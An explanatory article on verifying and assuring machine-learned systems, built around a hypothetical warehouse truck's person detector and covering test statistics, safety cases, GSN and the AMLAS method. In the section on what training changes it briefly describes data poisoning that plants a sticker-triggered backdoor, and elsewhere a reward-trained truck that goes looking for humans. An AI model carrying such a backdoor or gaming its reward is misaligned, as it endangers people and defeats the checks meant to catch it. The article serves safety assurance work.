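# Principles of Verification and Assurance for Learned AI Systems

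## What it means to verify and assure a learned system

A learned system is one in which at least one part acquired its behaviour through training on data or experience instead of from written instructions. Examples include image classifiers that detect tumours, cameras that monitor the road for a car, and chatbots. Verification and assurance are the engineering work used to justify relying on a system. The methods were developed for conventional software in aircraft, railways and power plants, where a programmer wrote down what the machine would do at each step and someone else could read it. Training produces no such written account, and much of the field is trying to find out what can replace it. Engineers often group the work under four principles (safety, traceability, reproducibility and independence), but these are hard to understand without some older vocabulary.

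### Verification, validation and assurance

A requirement states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough for someone to check. Verification is checking that the system meets its requirements. Validation is checking that those requirements, and the system built to them, serve the real need. Textbooks usually credit the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarizing the two as questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product?

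A project can do well on the first question and badly on the second. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, described an order-processing project whose team did excellent top-down programming but spent too little effort deciding what the system should do at the top level. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual procedure it replaced. Boehm argued that engineers who turn an arbitrary specification into a correct program have done only part of their job.

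Assurance means both justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use and the work of justifying that confidence. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, distinguishes evidence about how a team built a system from evidence about the finished product, and recommends combining the two in one structured argument. Assurance is weaker than a guarantee, and it needs people who try to make the system misbehave. Dstl suggests that if they find no negative evidence, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

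Definitions of "verification" and "validation" vary, so anyone reading across fields has to check which meaning is intended. The current edition of IEEE 1012, the engineers' association's verification and validation standard (IEEE, 2025), includes user needs in what a checker must establish. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, is narrower, with validation confirming "the particular requirements for a specific intended use". An older IEEE glossary had validation compare finished software with its specified requirements, which is verification in the sense used here. Some computer scientists reserve "verification" for mathematical proof. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data for tuning a model during development, but *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and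 Technology (IET), calls data with that role "verification data". NIST, the US standards institute, hasn't settled the definitions for AI either. It invited comments on the map of concepts in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, and in a separate draft framework it asked readers how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

### From need to test in conventional software

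A hypothetical driverless truck moves pallets around a warehouse. A neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) takes in the camera images and outputs a signal when a person is ahead. A separate brake controller, which a programmer wrote in ordinary code, responds to the signal. Any figures given for the truck are invented.

The brake controller shows how the conventional chain works, link by link.

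1. *Need to requirement.* The warehouse needs its pallets moved without injury to anyone. An engineer turns part of that into a sentence: braking begins within 100 milliseconds of the person signal. A checker compares the sentence with stopping distances and with what workers on the floor actually do. If it holds up, the checker can conclude that a controller which meets the requirement serves that part of the need.
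2. *Requirement to design.* In the design, the controller reads the signal every 20 milliseconds, computes for at most 10, and the brakes take at most 40 to engage. The worst case is 20 + 10 + 40 = 70 milliseconds. Before anyone has written a line of code, the checker knows that any program faithful to this design will be fast enough.
3. *Design to code.* The checker reads the program and finds the loop that polls the signal and the branch that applies the brakes. The checker also looks for parts of the design with no code behind them, and for code that no part of the design calls for. What follows is that the program implements the design, with nothing missing and nothing extra.
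4. *Code to test.* Engineers switch the signal on at 0.5, 1 and 2 metres per second and time the brakes. The result shows that the compiled program, on its real hardware, behaves as the text of the program led everyone to expect, in the cases they tried.

The last link is the weakest on its own, because nobody can test every case. The earlier links let the checker extend the result to 1.5 metres per second, because the checker has read the branch and knows that it does not depend on speed. A conventional test therefore mostly confirms an argument already made on paper. NIST (1996), writing about software in health care, described the aim as showing that engineers have implemented the requirements correctly and completely, and that each requirement traces back to one on the whole system. The lecture slides *Traceability* list common failures, including requirements that nobody tests and "gold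 plating", which means adding functions that nobody asked for.

Boehm's two questions apply at every stage of development. In a diagram from INCOSE (2022), the International Council on Systems Engineering, the team checks whether the requirements are defined correctly and whether they describe the right thing, then whether the design, and later the finished build, is both correct and the right one. A team that leaves validation until the end may find out very late that it has correctly built the wrong system.

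Real software projects fall well short of this picture, and it would be unfair to hold learned systems to a standard that conventional software never met. Boehm collected accounts of recent projects from his students and found requirements with phrases like "appropriate response", which no test can confirm or refute. Engineers had warned against such wording in 1961. He also reported a comparison of checking methods on programs with 28 known errors. Path testing, which exercises the different routes through a program, detected 18 of them, and branch testing detected 6. He wrote that even formal proof gives considerably less than a full guarantee, since published proofs of programs had turned out to contain errors. IET explains that roughly for this reason, conventional safety practice doesn't accept testing alone and requires analysis at every stage of the design.

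### Integrity levels and the operational domain

Checking costs money, and a fault in the truck's brakes matters more than one in its battery display. An integrity level is a grade, based on how bad a failure would be, that determines how much assurance work the system requires. IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016), the previous edition of IEEE 1012, lists the minimum tasks for each of four levels, and the current edition still ties its requirements to levels. One part of IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) is an international standard devoted to integrity levels.

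IEC 61508 also attaches a number to each grade. Across the grades, IET gives a range from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁵ for the probability that a safety function fails when needed, or from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Dstl also considers exposure. A thousand trucks with the same miss rate, doing the same work, produce a thousand times as many misses as one truck, so a design good enough for a trial may need much stronger evidence before a company buys a fleet.

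Any such number is meaningless without stated conditions. The operational domain is the stated set of conditions (places, inputs, users) under which a system is meant to work and claims about it hold. The truck's domain might be indoors, on a dry floor, with the main lights on, at up to 2 metres per second, among adults on foot. A cyclist on the loading ramp at dusk is outside that domain, and indoor testing, however extensive, doesn't support a claim about how the truck will behave near the cyclist.

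The central requirement for the truck's network is that, within the operational domain, it shall miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. An encounter is one person coming into or close to the truck's path, and a miss is an encounter in which the signal comes too late for the truck to stop, or not at all. The figure of 1 in 1,000 has to come from a hazard analysis, but for now it is taken as given. It corresponds to 10⁻³ failures per demand, the middle of the range in IEC 61508. The requirement looks ordinary, much like the one for the brakes.

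### What training changes

To build the detector, engineers collect images from warehouses, and annotators mark the people in them. A training program runs the network on these images, measures how far its output is from the marks, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times and saves the final weights as a file of numbers.

Nobody writes down what a person looks like for a learned person detector. Developers rely on examples instead, and Dstl notes that training data "partially expresses requirements". If no image shows a worker whose torso is hidden behind a large box, training will determine how the detector handles that case without anybody having decided. In conventional development, Dstl notes, precise low-level requirements are derived from the high-level intent, so a checker can relate an easily tested detail to the behaviour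 of the whole system. With learned components, the connection between intent and detailed requirements is much looser, and the separate pieces of evidence don't fit together as well. One response is to place requirements on the data. IET relays a list of these, including that the data should match the intent of the specification, carry consistent labels, and include stressful but realistic inputs as well as routine ones. A checker can verify these requirements, but good data only make a good detector likely.

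Learning weakens the third link, from design to code, the most. The detector has a small amount of code, mostly multiplication and addition, which a checker can verify in the usual way. But the same code could detect cats if it were given a different file of weights. No line of it corresponds to "miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters", and generally no single weight does either. The weights may also encode patterns that an engineer would not have chosen. IET repeats an anecdote, possibly untrue, about a program that was meant to pick out images of fish but sorted them by the fingers holding the fish. In conventional code, a reviewer would have caught a rule about fingers.

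Nearly everything therefore depends on the fourth link. For inputs that nobody has tried, the main evidence is statistical, although mathematical proof can settle some narrow properties of some networks. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same answer for the same image, but the checker cannot tell in advance what that answer will be. Engineers therefore keep a held-out test set, examples that they leave out of training and design choices and use only to measure the finished model. From the results, they estimate how the model will perform on untried inputs.

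If the true miss rate is *p* and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* test encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector with *p* = 0.001, just bad enough to fail the requirement, gets through 1,000 encounters without a miss about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is poor evidence that a detector meets the requirement. To reduce this chance to 5%, the engineers need about 3,000 encounters with no miss. If they accept one miss, they need about 4,750. The encounters also have to be separate and representative of those that will occur in the warehouse, so 3,000 frames of the same man walking past a shelf would not be enough.

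The same reasoning gives impractically long test times for the per-hour figures. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour with 95% confidence takes some 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of one machine running continuously. For 10⁻⁹ it takes about 340,000 years. IET concludes that testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate the levels that functional safety standards require. Conventional systems have the same limitation, but they can also rely on the other links.

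A statistical result is also an average, and an average can hide a pattern in the failures. Suppose that 1 encounter in 2,000 involves someone crouching, and that the detector misses every crouching person and nobody else. Its miss rate is then 1 in 2,000, which meets the requirement, and a large enough test will almost certainly confirm that. The detector therefore passes verification, but it fails validation because the vehicle will drive at every person who crouches to pick something up. More than one in five test sets of 3,000 encounters would contain no crouching person.

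A single wrong character can break conventional software, but a checker who reads the program can often work out which functions an edit could affect. Retraining the detector with a few hundred extra images from the cold store, by contrast, can change every weight, and improving performance among the freezers may worsen it in the loading bay. Changes to a camera image that are too small for a person to notice can also flip a network's output. Dstl warns that an attacker who alters only a small amount of training data can plant a backdoor, a response that appears only in very specific circumstances, such as when someone wears a certain sticker. A test set without the sticker would not reveal the backdoor. The same weights can also produce different outputs on the truck's computer if it stores numbers less precisely than the machine that trained them. Dstl advises testing again after every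 change to data, algorithm or hardware.

There was no agreed practice for all this when IET published its guide. The guide gives an order of preference from a 2024 ISO/IEC report. The first choice is to use existing standards wherever they fit, as they do for the truck's brake controller. Where they don't fit, the second is to identify the principle behind each conventional rule and argue that some other measure satisfies it. If that fails too, the third is to keep the learned part away from anything that affects safety. The truck's owner can only do this by giving up the detector or relying on something else to protect people.

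### Kinds of system

How much of the chain survives depends on what sort of system it is.

- A hand-written rule system, like the brake controller, is the contrast case: a person wrote every rule, and another person can read it.
- A narrow network with fixed weights, like the truck's detector, does one task and stays the same after release, so its test results remain relevant for as long as the conditions do.
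- A controller trained by trial and error has a reward to maximise in place of labelled examples, and the reward may encourage the wrong thing; in IET's example, a truck rewarded for each human it detects may go looking for humans.
- A model updated after approval is no longer quite the model that anyone approved, and IET considers learning during operation inconsistent with conventional safety standards, which require a fresh assessment before each change goes into service.
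- A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, can take on many tasks that nobody fixed in advance, so a complete list of requirements to verify it against does not exist.
- An agent is a general-purpose model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal, which means that an early error can alter files, accounts or machines before anyone has looked at the result.

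## Which principles have been proposed, and by whom

There is no agreed set of principles for assuring learned systems, but there are many lists of ethical principles for AI. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) reports that public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets between 2014 and 2019. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues) cites a survey of 84 sets, of which 73 included transparency, 68 included justice and fairness, and 60 included non-maleficence (doing no harm).

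There is a fair amount of agreement about values, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to check a person detector. For example, a commitment to transparency doesn't settle how many test encounters to run. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, add that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer is keeping to its principles. They want developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner said assurance methods were two, three or four steps behind deployment.

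### Five lists compared

Several groups have tried to write something more practical, each for a different purpose. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) for people who want mathematical proof. For *A survey on artificial intelligence assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang needed a definition of assurance broad enough to cover decades of research. Falco and colleagues wrote for auditors.

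The other two lists come from regulators. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) issued ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) calls them practically identical to the list that American, Canadian and British regulators released together in 2021 (MHRA, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*). IMDRF's later draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), maps the principles to steps in a device's life. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, presented four themes to a conference of aviation authorities in September.

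| Source | What the list contains | Overlap with safety, traceability, reproducibility and independence |
|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues | Model the environment using monitored assumptions and data; specify the whole system; abstract and explain learned parts; use randomised and quantitative methods; build to a specification, with checks in design and operation | Safety, as a property to prove |
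| Batarseh and colleagues | A process, at every stage of engineering, for outcomes that are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layperson, ethical, unbiased and fair | None by name |
| Falco and colleagues | Risk assessments before use; audit trails; adherence to the rules of each jurisdiction | Safety and traceability, inside an independent audit |
| IMDRF | Intended use; sound engineering and security; representative data; separate test data; suitable reference standards; suitable model design; the human-AI team; realistic testing; information for users; monitoring and control of retraining | All four, with independence mainly a matter of test data |
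| EASA | AI assurance, including data management; transparency and explainability; human oversight; ethics and societal acceptance | Safety, control of versions, and some independent checking |

These proposals differ in kind, so they aren't really rivals. An audit trail is a thing to build, fairness is a quality of outcomes, and a method for generating tests is a research programme. The proposals also define "assurance" differently. Batarseh and colleagues would not call a safe detector assured if nobody could explain its outputs to a layperson. The same detector could meet the narrower definition in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which is grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk.

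### Principles for mathematical proof

Seshia and colleagues list principles meant to make formal verification workable for learned systems. In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes a model of the system, *S*, a model of its environment, *E*, and a property, Φ. It checks whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E* and, if not, usually supplies a counterexample. All three inputs are hard to write for learned systems.

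Engineers traditionally give the environment model, *E*, more freedom than the real world has, so that a proof covers the worst case. But if the model of the warehouse lets a person appear anywhere at any moment, the verifier will always find a collision, and its warnings become useless. Seshia and colleagues propose working out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee Φ, and choosing ones that the machine can monitor as it runs. For the truck, one such assumption might be that nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second. They also want engineers to collect data on real and simulated environments and keep updating *E* from it.

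The property is harder to specify, because nobody can define a person formally in terms of pixels. Seshia and colleagues therefore specify the whole system rather than its learned part, requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is a good choice because it is much closer to what the warehouse needs. The perception problem remains, though, because the truck still has to sense the object. They acknowledge that checking the property requires a set of sensors.

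For *S*, they suggest replacing the network with a simpler mathematical abstraction and carrying its uncertainty through to the model of the whole system. Explanations of individual predictions would also help. Their fourth principle, on computation, is that tools should generate varied but realistic test data and measure both whether a property holds and how well. The fifth is to construct systems that satisfy their specification from the start, with run-time checks for whatever the designers couldn't settle in advance. They describe these principles as a starting point, and it is fair to read them as a research agenda.

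### A survey of assurance methods

Batarseh and colleagues searched for work from 1985 to 2021 on assurance, validation, verification and testing across many branches of AI, and found more than 200 works that presented methods. Until the early 1990s, most dealt with knowledge-based systems, which draw conclusions from rules written by people. By the 2010s, the focus had moved to statistical learning. Many of the older methods therefore depend on readable rules, which a trained detector lacks.

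The survey also projects trends for each branch, but these deserve less weight because none of the trend lines is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (their p-values range from 0.15 to 0.97).

Each work then received a score out of ten, with one point or none for each of these:

- a focus on the inner workings of AI
- a formal description of the method
- reported success rates
- a large dataset for testing
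- applicability to big systems
- a declaration by the authors that they had achieved an assured system
- no obvious limitations
- generality across AI systems
- a real-world application
- comparison with other methods

A high score can help a reader find a worked-out method with data and an application, but it doesn't show that the method made any system safer. Two of the points depend on authors declaring their own success, and a dataset counts as much as a comparison with rivals. Work that sets out problems or procedures scores poorly. A 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on open problems in AI safety and a 2020 paper by Raji and colleagues on internal auditing at Google each scored 3. The table also includes Batarseh's own earlier papers, which scored 7, 4 and 8.

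The survey concludes that the most successful methods were specific to one branch of AI and one goal. But its scoring rewards generality, and one of the only two works with full marks is listed as "Generic". The scores are little use for choosing principles. The point for datasets is somewhat relevant to reproducibility, but no point depends on whether anyone could trace the evidence to a particular model, or on who did the checking.

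### The case for four principles

None of the lists consists of safety, traceability, reproducibility and independence. The argument for treating these four as basic is that people need them before they can rely on someone else's claim. The warehouse owner has to know what the supplier must show (safety), what the evidence is about (traceability), whether anyone can check it again (reproducibility) and whether to believe it (independence). One way to test this argument is to remove each principle in turn and see what goes wrong, again with invented figures.

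Without the safety principle, the supplier can test the wrong thing very well. Its records are complete, an outside laboratory ran the test, and anyone can repeat it. The laboratory found that the detector picks out 99.95% of the people in a set of photographs. But a test on still photographs can't reveal that the signal sometimes comes half a second too late for the truck to stop. Nobody measured the delay because nobody began by asking how the truck could hurt someone.

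Now suppose the laboratory did measure the right thing and recorded no misses in 3,000 encounters. The supplier has since retrained the detector twice, and its file names don't distinguish the versions, so the owner can't find out whether the laboratory tested the one on the trucks. A mathematical proof would have the same problem, since a theorem about one set of weights may not hold after retraining.

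Disagreements about test results are hard to settle unless the tests are reproducible. Suppose the owner repeats the test on the right detector and counts four misses where the laboratory counted none. The lighting may have been different, or the results may have differed by chance. An unchanged detector that misses 1 encounter in 2,000 on average will get through 3,000 without a miss about 22% of the time and miss four or more about 7% of the time. Unless the two sides recorded the test conditions and agreed beforehand how far results may differ, they can't tell which count to trust.

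A lack of independence is easier to overlook, because everything else can look fine. If the supplier takes its test images from the same warehouse in the same week as its training images, anyone who reruns the test will get the same inflated score. IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider whether patients, sites or methods of acquiring data could make the training and test sets dependent. The people and tools involved can also share blind spots. A telecoms practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* argued that one AI system should produce code and a different one should produce the guardrails around it, much as developers shouldn't be the only testers of their own work.

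Of the four principles, safety is a goal, and the other three are conditions on the evidence for it. The four depend on each other, since nobody can repeat a test without a record of what it contained. But each can fail while the others hold, which is a reason to treat them separately. Brundage and colleagues took a different approach but reached similar recommendations, including audit trails, third-party auditing, and computing power for academics, who otherwise can't verify industry's claims.

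A team can follow all four and still overlook a hazard, such as the worker who crouches in front of the truck.

### Other candidates

Transparency is the most common principle in the ethical lists, but Porter and colleagues give it a supporting role, behind justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for human autonomy. That seems right for assurance. A supplier could publish every weight in the detector, and the warehouse owner might still learn nothing useful. Transparency helps when it lets someone trace, repeat or independently check a claim. It also gives users information for their own decisions, a use the four principles don't cover. IMDRF wants users to know a device's limitations and how it performs for relevant subgroups.

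Human oversight is a safety measure that may not work. A supervisor watching twenty screens won't stop a truck that has to brake within a second. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough alone, and IMDRF wants manufacturers to assess the human and the device as a team. Respect for human autonomy, as Porter and colleagues use the term, goes beyond oversight to include people's capacity to act on their own reasons. A truck that never touches anyone could still violate this principle if it forced warehouse staff to work at its pace.

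Fairness probably has the strongest case for being a separate principle. Part of it fits under safety, since a team can set a separate limit on how often the system misses wheelchair users. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly treat racial bias as a hazard to identify and mitigate. But Porter and colleagues' principle of justice also covers who benefits and who bears the remaining risk. If the owner saves on wages while the floor staff face the risk of collisions, a team cannot use the miss rate to decide whether that is acceptable. In a system that decides on loans, fairness might well be the main requirement.

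Robustness means that small changes in the input don't cause abrupt changes in the output. It is something to require and test, but it is too narrow to be a goal in itself. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that accurate perception is what matters, and even a detector that never signals is perfectly robust.

Proportionality determines how much work the other principles require, as integrity levels do in conventional engineering. EASA calls it a cornerstone and bases the amount of work on both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

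### Assurance from the surrounding system

Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with much of this literature about where to look for assurance. They distinguish a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers try to justify confidence in the learned part itself, from a "dependability" perspective, which they favour. Engineers who take the dependability perspective trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that they can assure by conventional means.

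Their reasons start with the limits of testing. If a system runs for *n* hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, it has roughly a 50% chance of running another *n* hours without failure. With conventional engineering, an assessor who is confident from analysis of the design that the system contains no serious faults can expect about 10*n* further hours without failure. A team can also start with limited operation. It needs 10,000 hours of testing to support 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and experience from that year helps to support the next.

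All this depends on the prior confidence, which comes from near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for learned components, so those components may not qualify for the tenfold gain. A guard written in ordinary code can qualify. In their example, an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a set portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when it strays, and a conventional guidance system can take over, whatever the learned controller was doing.

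The truck could similarly have a laser scanner and a short program that brakes for any object within 2 metres. The program would not need to recognise a person, but it would brake hard for every stray sheet of plastic, so the learned detector would still be useful for slowing the truck earlier and more gently. Most of the demanding evidence would then concern the scanner, its program and the brakes.

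Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the approach has difficulty with perception. A guard that checks planned movements against the learned system's picture of the world will inherit any mistakes in that picture. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" or "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same object tracks would have had no better warning.

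Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept a spectrum between the two perspectives. They would allow learned guards in the middle layers, where these can reduce how often the crude conventional backup is needed, but would make strong claims only for the backup. This is convincing wherever a crude backup is possible. For general-purpose language models, they doubt that general rules built into guards can provide assurance, because a guard would have to interpret the situation in which someone is using the model and cannot do so reliably.

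## Safety: from hazards to a safety case

A supplier can't show that the truck's camera-based detector is safe by measuring the detector alone, because how accurate it has to be depends on backups such as the laser scanner. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 may be acceptable with the scanner fitted but far too dangerous without it.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that safety only has meaning within a wider system and the setting where it operates. In one of their medical examples, the requirements on a cancer-screening model depend on how closely an independent clinician scrutinises its output. In another, models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to admission criteria. These criteria vary between hospitals and with demand for beds, so an unchanged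 model could give much worse predictions at a new hospital.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

Accuracy counts all errors equally, though some are much worse than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than one that reads it as 30 mph. A detector could also avoid missing anyone by always signalling a person, but then the truck would never move.

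A vehicle can detect objects correctly and still be unsafe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes incidents involving robotaxis and other automated vehicles. One robotaxi was following a long articulated bus and detected both halves of it, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear, which the car then crashed into. Another robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath.

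A vehicle can also create risk without hitting anything, for example by delaying emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. A car that stops because it can't handle a situation safely may block a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone.

### From hazards to a requirement for the camera

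Safety engineers start with the possible harm and work back towards the components. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. To find the truck's hazards, engineers would walk the floor, talk to the staff and go through each step of a delivery. Their list might include:

- the truck keeps moving towards a person in its path
- it moves off again while someone is under the load
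- it stops so hard that the pallet slides off
- it breaks down across a fire exit
- it drives out through the loading door and leaves its operational domain

Koopman and Widen particularly emphasize vehicles leaving their operational domain. A pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather, but a driverless vehicle has no one aboard with that responsibility, so it has to keep itself within its stated conditions and respond acceptably if they suddenly change, for example if the warehouse lights fail.

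The engineers then try to eliminate each hazard, or at least reduce it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, designers first try to remove fuel and sources of ignition. If that isn't enough, they add a suppression system and then have to consider what happens when it fails. In the warehouse, a wall between trucks and people would eliminate collisions, but the staff need to cross the aisles. A laser stop reduces collisions but makes a sliding pallet more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even the best methods of hazard analysis are imperfect and depend on skill and experience.

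Somebody also has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the new system with an existing one, consulting existing standards, or asking people who know the setting well. These methods can give very different answers. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so Bloomfield and Rushby note that 1 death per billion miles might seem a reasonable target for driverless cars. But they also quote Herbert Diess, then Volkswagen's chief executive, who thought a tenfold improvement was far from enough. About 3,200 people a year were dying on German roads, and he said that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster.

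Aviation has a stricter criterion, which requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. If those aeroplanes make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, the limit is roughly 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

Suppose the warehouse owner looks at the accident record of its forklifts, consults the staff, and decides to tolerate at most one collision with a person per 1,000 truck-years. (The truck's figures are again invented.) For a fleet of 50 trucks, that is one collision every 20 years. A survey finds 100 path conflicts per truck per year, which are encounters in which the truck will hit a person unless it brakes. The camera and the laser stop may therefore both fail in at most 1 in 100,000 conflicts.

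The engineers have to divide this allowance between the two. Conventional analysis has convinced them that the laser stop fails in no more than 1 conflict in 100, which leaves 1 in 1,000 for the camera:

100 conflicts per year × 1/1,000 missed by the camera × 1/100 missed by the laser stop = 1/1,000 collisions per year

This determines the detector's requirement. Without the laser stop, the camera would have to miss no more than 1 conflict in 100,000, and the engineers would need about a hundred times as many test encounters to show that it did.

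The multiplication is only valid if the two failures are independent. If the laser stop failed every time the camera did, the truck would have one collision every 10 years. The calculation also assumes that the detector does no worse in real conflicts than in the tests, and that there are still only 100 conflicts a year. If the owner narrows the aisles to fit in more racking and the number of conflicts triples, so does the collision rate, even though the truck is unchanged.

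### The safety case and its notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A claim in a safety case might be that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 conflicts. The evidence consists of observations or measurements, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim and how smaller claims support a larger one.

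*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Researchers at the University of York and the British firm Adelard gave the practice a conceptual basis in the 1990s, drawing on Stephen Toulmin's philosophical work on informal logic. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before approval. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for extending the practice to the most capable AI models.

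Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Goals are claims, strategies explain how the author breaks a goal into smaller ones, and solutions are references to evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications hang off the side. A small part of the truck's diagram, written out as text, might look like this:

- Goal 1: The truck is acceptably safe for moving pallets in this warehouse.
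  - Context: indoors, dry floor, main lights on, up to 2 metres per second, adults on foot.
  - Strategy: argue over each hazard on the list.
    - Goal 2: The truck hits a person at most once per 1,000 truck-years.
      - Assumption: there are at most 100 path conflicts per truck per year.
      - Assumption: the camera and the laser stop fail independently.
      - Strategy: argue over the two ways of stopping.
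        - Goal 3: The camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 conflicts. Solution: held-out test results for the detector version on the trucks.
        - Goal 4: The laser stop fails in fewer than 1 in 100 conflicts. Solution: fault analysis and brake tests.
    - Goal 5: A sudden stop does not throw the load. (Undeveloped.)

In GSN, a diamond under a goal means that nobody has developed the argument for it yet. The layout makes it easy to spot some weaknesses that a reviewer could easily miss in a 200-page report. For example, Goal 2 depends heavily on the two failures being independent, and that assumption has no evidence under it. But the diagram can't show whether the list of hazards is complete, because a hazard that nobody thought of won't appear in it.

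### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method, applies this kind of reasoning to learned components, mainly those trained on labelled data before release. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made GSN pattern, and the completed patterns form the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that a complete pass produces 34 pieces of evidence.

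1. *Scoping.* The team describes the system, its environment and the learned component, and works out which safety requirements fall on the component. At this point the requirement doesn't mention any machine-learning metric. For the truck, it is that the camera signals a person in time to stop in all but 1 in 1,000 conflicts. The team records, as an explicit assumption, that the analysis of the whole system got this requirement right.
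2. *Requirements.* The team translates the requirement into something it can measure on a model. In the guidance's road example, identifying pedestrians "in their correct position" becomes a limit on the box that the model draws around each one, which may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. There are always requirements for both performance and robustness, the latter covering things like lighting and a person's pose. Experts then review the requirements, or the team simulates a system that obeys them.
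3. *Data.* The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. The truck's images should come from the right camera height and from every shift, and the annotators need a rule for marking people who are half hidden. The team then prepares separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. *Model learning.* Developers train the model and check it on the internal test data. They also have to argue that the way they trained it was adequate.
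5. *Verification.* Engineers check the model against each performance and robustness requirement, using the verification data, which they have kept out of development.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model on the truck's computer and test it with the rest of the system. Time limits belong here because they depend on the hardware.

Problems in one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the detector misses people in the cold store, the developers may need more data or a different requirement.

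Hawkins and colleagues show why data matters with the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was very high, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, and doctors would use it on both sexes. Labels matter too. In a study of retinal images, a model's errors fell by 30% after researchers replaced labels chosen by majority vote among three specialists with labels the specialists had agreed on through adjudication.

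The second stage is probably where a team is most likely to lose the connection with safety. One of the guidance's sample requirements is to identify the presence of a person "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Accuracy on individual frames doesn't show how often the truck's detector would miss a person for a whole encounter, because someone half hidden by a box in one frame is usually half hidden in the next, and the detector may miss every frame until impact. If it missed 7% of frames independently, it would miss three in a row only about once in 2,900 tries, which seems close to what the truck needs. Since the misses aren't independent, the team would have to count whole encounters to learn the actual rate.

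### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers have standards for much of this work. Those from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover road vehicles in series production, so they don't apply to a warehouse truck. The truck's supplier could still borrow from them.

The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, meaning the risk from malfunctions. Koopman and Widen note that it implicitly assumes a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. This assumption fits a learned detector poorly, because the detector can miss everyone who crouches even when no part of the truck malfunctions.

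ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification is incomplete or the technology isn't good enough. ISO says the standard is particularly relevant to machine learning. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as a crouching worker in dim light, and try to reduce the number of unknown dangerous scenarios. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach still presumes that developers can write a complete enough specification before release.

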